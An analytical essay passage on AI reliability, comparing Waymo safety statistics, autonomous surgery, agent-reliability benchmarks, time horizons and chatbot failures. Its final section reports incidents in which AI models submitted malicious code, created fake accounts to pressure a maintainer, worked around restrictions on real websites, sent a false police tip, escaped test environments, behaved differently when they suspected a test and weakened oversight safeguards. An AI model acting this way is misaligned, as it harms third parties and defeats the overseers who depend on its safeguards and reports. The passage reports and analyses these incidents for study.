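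At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce six involvements. If Waymo had only two, a fleet no safer than people would have about a 6% chance of a result that low. With three, the chance would be 15%. Even these figures may overstate Waymo's safety, because nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

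As far as the public record shows, Waymos have caused no deaths in 271 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths caused per 100 million miles. The fair comparison is with the rate of deaths caused by the average driver's own mistakes, not with the full human death rate, which is higher.

Serious injuries are the best guide in the meantime. Waymo's figures up to March 2026 imply that its cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction is between about 83% and 99%. This is larger than the reduction for injuries in general, which makes a lower death rate likely. The serious-injury record would be less reassuring if the cars had a rare fault that could kill many people at once.

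### Failures that many cars share

Waymo's cars share software, so a single fault can make many of them fail in the same way. Such faults are hard to see in an average. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. Waymo recalled the software and corrected how it predicted the movement of towed vehicles.

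Waymo's cars had a more persistent problem with school buses. US law requires drivers to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, and in October 2025 federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Austin's school district counted about 20 similar violations, some after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

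A software recall can correct every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers. But the first correction may not work, as with the Austin violations, and every car in the fleet has the same fault until one does.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars did this at once that the requests piled up.

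Remote help normally makes the system more reliable. A car that can stop and ask for help has an option much like Vendrov's "I don't know", which it can use whenever stopping is safe. But the backup works only if the cars don't all need it at once. Multiplying the chance of a confused car by the chance of a slow reply would have badly underestimated the risk that night. Crash statistics also don't capture the harm, since a stationary robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting anything.

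### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, explained the slow progress much as Vance had. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work." He had taken a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo around 2014. He guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, which would be about two years per nine, but he gave no measurements.

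Karpathy also thought that self-driving was nowhere near finished. The fleets were small and lost money, and remote workers did more than passengers realised. In a sense, he said, companies had moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them." He will consider the job finished when people no longer need a driving licence.

Waymo's growth has since weakened the point about small fleets. It had about 2,000 cars in the summer of 2025 and more than 3,600 a year later. Waymo says its remote workers advise the cars and do not steer them, but the federal crash database doesn't distinguish advice from remote driving. Karpathy, who admitted he knew no specifics of Waymo's system, may still be right about the economics, since a car drives half its miles empty and earns nothing on them. He is clearly right by the standard of the driving licence, as no company has a car that can drive itself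 anywhere in any conditions.

Schneier's post also covers a dispute over how fast driverless cars should expand. A neurosurgeon writing in the *New York Times* called them a "public health breakthrough" and wanted them adopted quickly, just as doctors end a trial early when a treatment is clearly working. A critic of the industry answered that regulators would halt a drug trial after so many deaths. But a drug trial compares deaths among treated patients with deaths in a control group, and the equivalent comparison for injuries strongly favours Waymo. The critic's argument is stronger against companies that publish too little data for anyone to make the comparison.

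### Better models or easier roads

Part of Waymo's reliability comes from limiting the task, as Vance's team did at McDonald's. Its cars stay within chosen areas and use detailed maps. They also carry other sensors besides cameras, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the need for several kinds of sensor first. Waymo has also called the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) interprets this as a remark about Tesla. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also has experience from hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

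No published experiment separates the contribution of the neural networks from that of the sensors, maps and routes, but crash studies give a hint. In 2017 Teoh and Kidd found that Google's cars, which then had test drivers on board, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. Waymo's researchers found a 55% reduction over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and the 2026 IIHS study found 68%. The methods differ, but the results show no tenfold improvement, or another "nine" of reliability, relative to human drivers. Engineers worked largely on removing the test driver and covering more streets at a similar level of safety.

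This supports Vance's view that most of the work remains after a good demonstration. It doesn't show that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, because the task grew as the cars improved. Better models have probably helped Waymo expand, since it could hardly have added so many cities in 2026 if each had needed as much preparation as Phoenix. The comparison with human drivers still covers only surface streets, although Waymo began taking the public on freeways in November 2025.

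### Surgery

Autonomous surgery is at a much earlier stage. Surgeons operate the robots now common in hospitals, so a patient's survival is little evidence of what a machine could do alone. In July 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University published one of the most advanced autonomous results, from a system called SRT-H. It learned from recordings of people performing the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. One network chose the next step, or a correction if something had gone wrong, and another moved the instruments.

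SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders without human help. The organs came from dead pigs, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or breathing. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

Vance's figure for cosmetic surgery was one death in 300,000 operations. By the 3/*n* rule, a robot would need about 900,000 operations without a death to show it was as safe, over 100,000 times as many as SRT-H performed. Gallbladder removal is riskier than cosmetic surgery, so the standard would be lower. But Waymo collected its evidence by driving millions of miles with a person ready to take over. For a surgical robot to do the same, surgeons would have to supervise it through a very large number of real operations.

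## Language models and AI agents from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Vance could treat a language model's mistakes as minor, because a user could delete a bad paragraph. Mistakes matter more with AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. There are no records of agents' failures comparable to police records of car crashes, so most of the evidence about agents comes from tests, which can measure reliability up to about 90% or 99% but little beyond that.

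### Accuracy and consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) directly tested whether capability has outrun reliability. They argued that a success rate leaves out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. An agent that fails on the same tenth of its tasks every time is easier to work with than one that fails on a random tenth, though both score 90%. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics for them.

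| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two |
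| Safety (2) | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious its violations are |

The metrics are meant to be independent of ability. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It omits safety, because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

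The team released the paper in February 2026. A later version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The team left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors. It ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded requests, altered tool interfaces and deliberate faults.

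Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Agents' stated confidence moved closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA the newer models were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

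This finding is narrower than it may sound, because it rests on metrics designed to remove the effect of accuracy. An agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% fails a quarter as often, a gain of 0.6 nines in Vance's terms, but may show no improvement on these metrics. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. The test is also too small to assess the risk of disasters. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, so even if none failed, the result would show only that the failure rate was below about 2%. The paper cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

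### How errors compound

Failures can compound over repeated runs, as they do over the chained tools in leogao's example. If the runs are independent, an agent with a 90% success rate succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. But if the agent always succeeds at 90% of its tasks and always fails at the rest, it still succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of them. Real agents fall between these cases, so outcome consistency matters to anyone who wants to use one repeatedly.

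A similar calculation applies to longer tasks. If an agent has the same chance of ruining its work in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person *h* hours would complete a task of *t* hours with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). The longest tasks it could complete at a success rate of *q* would take a person *h* × log₂(1/*q*) hours. If *h* is 10, the agent would complete 80% of tasks that take 3.2 hours, 99% of those that take about 9 minutes and 99.99% of those that take about 5 seconds.

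METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures these lengths and calls them time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR records how long skilled professionals take on software tasks, runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve relating the agent's success to human working time. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gave METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate predicts.

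The individual runs show why a constant failure rate fits badly. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If its failure rate were constant, it would have at most a 7% chance of passing all six runs of such a task. Most of its failures therefore depended on the task rather than on bad luck during a run. Someone who could tell the two groups apart beforehand could rely on GPT-5 much more than a 50% success rate suggests, but retrying would not help with the tasks it always failed.

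In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another departure from the constant rate. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

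The horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, has grown quickly since GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50% success. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

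Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble those at 50% and 80%. That would give some support to Vance's rule that each additional nine of reliability takes another unit of effort. Under the constant-rate model, doubling the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks of a fixed length, so at 3.6 months per doubling, each nine would take about a year. A curve through GPT-5's two measured horizons gives about 15 months. However,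 both estimates extrapolate from success rates below 90%, and equal time does not mean equal effort, because AI companies spend far more each year than the year before.

These horizons don't compare agents with people, since people also fail at long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead looks for the task length at which a model's success rate falls below the human one. The figure in the title depends heavily on METR's human results. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. Vance's comparison is hard to make here because nobody has measured human reliability on this work as thoroughly as governments have measured the reliability of drivers.

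### Tests and real work

Agents do less well on the jobs that AI companies actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's researchers used coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the main results. On work that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% of assignments without human help in October, up from 23% in March. On work of four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models.

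*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the other 75% of that coding work as failures. But OpenAI counted only assignments completed without human intervention, so the 75% also includes any that succeeded after one correction from a researcher. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise since March does not reliably measure improvement.

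These figures don't fit a constant failure rate either. Doubling the length of a task should have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, but the agents managed 35%. On short tasks they did worse than the model predicts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used company data to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports these estimates as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The lengths projected from METR's results were 41 and 33 times longer. Naam inferred those projections from a general index of benchmark scores, so the ratios are rough, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a researcher's request often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge of a project.

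### Where checking supplies the nines

Some of the most reliable results from language models have come from checking their work rather than improving each answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues described MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. MAKER asked a small language model for one move at a time, with the strategy written into the request. It threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, counted the rest as votes, and kept asking until one move led by a set margin.

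Suppose one vote in 500 is wrong. Without voting, the system would make a mistake about every 500 moves. If it waits until one move leads by three votes, the wrong move wins only about once in 499³, or 124 million, decisions. A few extra requests per move therefore raise the reliability of each move from 99.8% to just over 99.999999%, and the chance of any error in the whole puzzle falls below 1%.

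This method needs a task that someone has already divided into small, well-defined steps. Like any majority vote, it also needs the mistakes to be independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

A proof checker avoids this weakness because it doesn't share the model's tendencies. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the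 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

An author with six nines of reliability per line would still make about 17 mistakes in a text of that length. Claude didn't need to be that reliable, because Lean rejects invalid steps and Claude can try again. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

Many other tasks have no such checker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that METR added in November. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI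 capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work without automatic checking.

In other jobs, people can spot an error only after it is too late to prevent it, as when a customer notices a wrong refund or a surgeon sees a bad cut.

### Drive-throughs and chatbots

Vance's team had made an ordering system at McDonald's reliable by letting it say very little. McDonald's sold its voice-technology unit to IBM in 2021, and the two companies tested automated ordering at more than 100 American restaurants before ending the trial in 2024. In 2022, an analyst at the investment bank BTIG put the system's accuracy at just over 80%, which is below one nine (90%). Customers posted videos of it adding unwanted items to their orders.

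Other chains kept using voice ordering, sometimes with a lot of human help. Presto, a supplier of drive-through systems, disclosed in 2023 that remote workers assisted with more than 70% of orders. Taco Bell had voice ordering at over 500 restaurants by August 2025, and one customer had ordered 18,000 cups of water. That month, Taco Bell's technology chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company was reconsidering where to use voice ordering.

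These errors are minor, and an employee at the window can usually correct them. Vance's estimate for McDonald's staff, one incident in 2.5 billion, was for racist abuse of a customer, which is more serious. AI companies have mostly published how often their models reply harmfully to requests that break their rules. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless answers to 98.76% of such requests, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor.

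Ordinary users make far fewer of these requests. If one conversation in 10,000 contained one (a figure invented for illustration), a harmful reply would occur about once in 800,000 conversations. That is still some 3,000 times Vance's rough rate for the staff. Vance's rate would be a very demanding standard for any chatbot. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so at that rate it would produce about one abusive reply a day.

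Averages also miss faults that affect every user at once. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to the software around the language model. The change had been active for 16 hours and added instructions to match the tone of other people's posts and not to fear offending the "politically correct". An abusive cashier doesn't change how cashiers in other restaurants behave, but this single edit changed Grok's replies across X, much as one software fault can affect a whole fleet of driverless cars.

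Vance distinguished between error and misalignment in the comments, and Grok's posts don't fit neatly into either category. Grok had not misread the posts it answered, and xAI had asked for much of the behaviour, though not for the result.

### Unintended actions on real systems

Vance warned that commercially successful systems might still fail badly in conditions nobody anticipated. Two reports from October 2026 describe failures in conditions developers had not prepared for, though the harm was small.

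The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described the more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute said no harm resulted.

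When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation, and the incident is closer to misalignment than to error. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect suspicion of the test, which would not protect anyone in a real situation that a model recognized as real.

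Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered Claude's actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

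Better perception could keep a model from mistaking a real police form for part of an exercise, but it won't stop a model from evading a restriction it recognises. The two kinds of incident can look the same from outside, so investigators need the model's reasoning or a replay to tell which happened.

It is even harder to establish how often incidents occur. EconoTimes also reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. Whether that is a high rate depends on how many tests OpenAI ran, and Pan and colleagues note that records of AI incidents rarely include how many opportunities there were for one to occur. The count also depends on monitoring, which agents may be able to affect. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.
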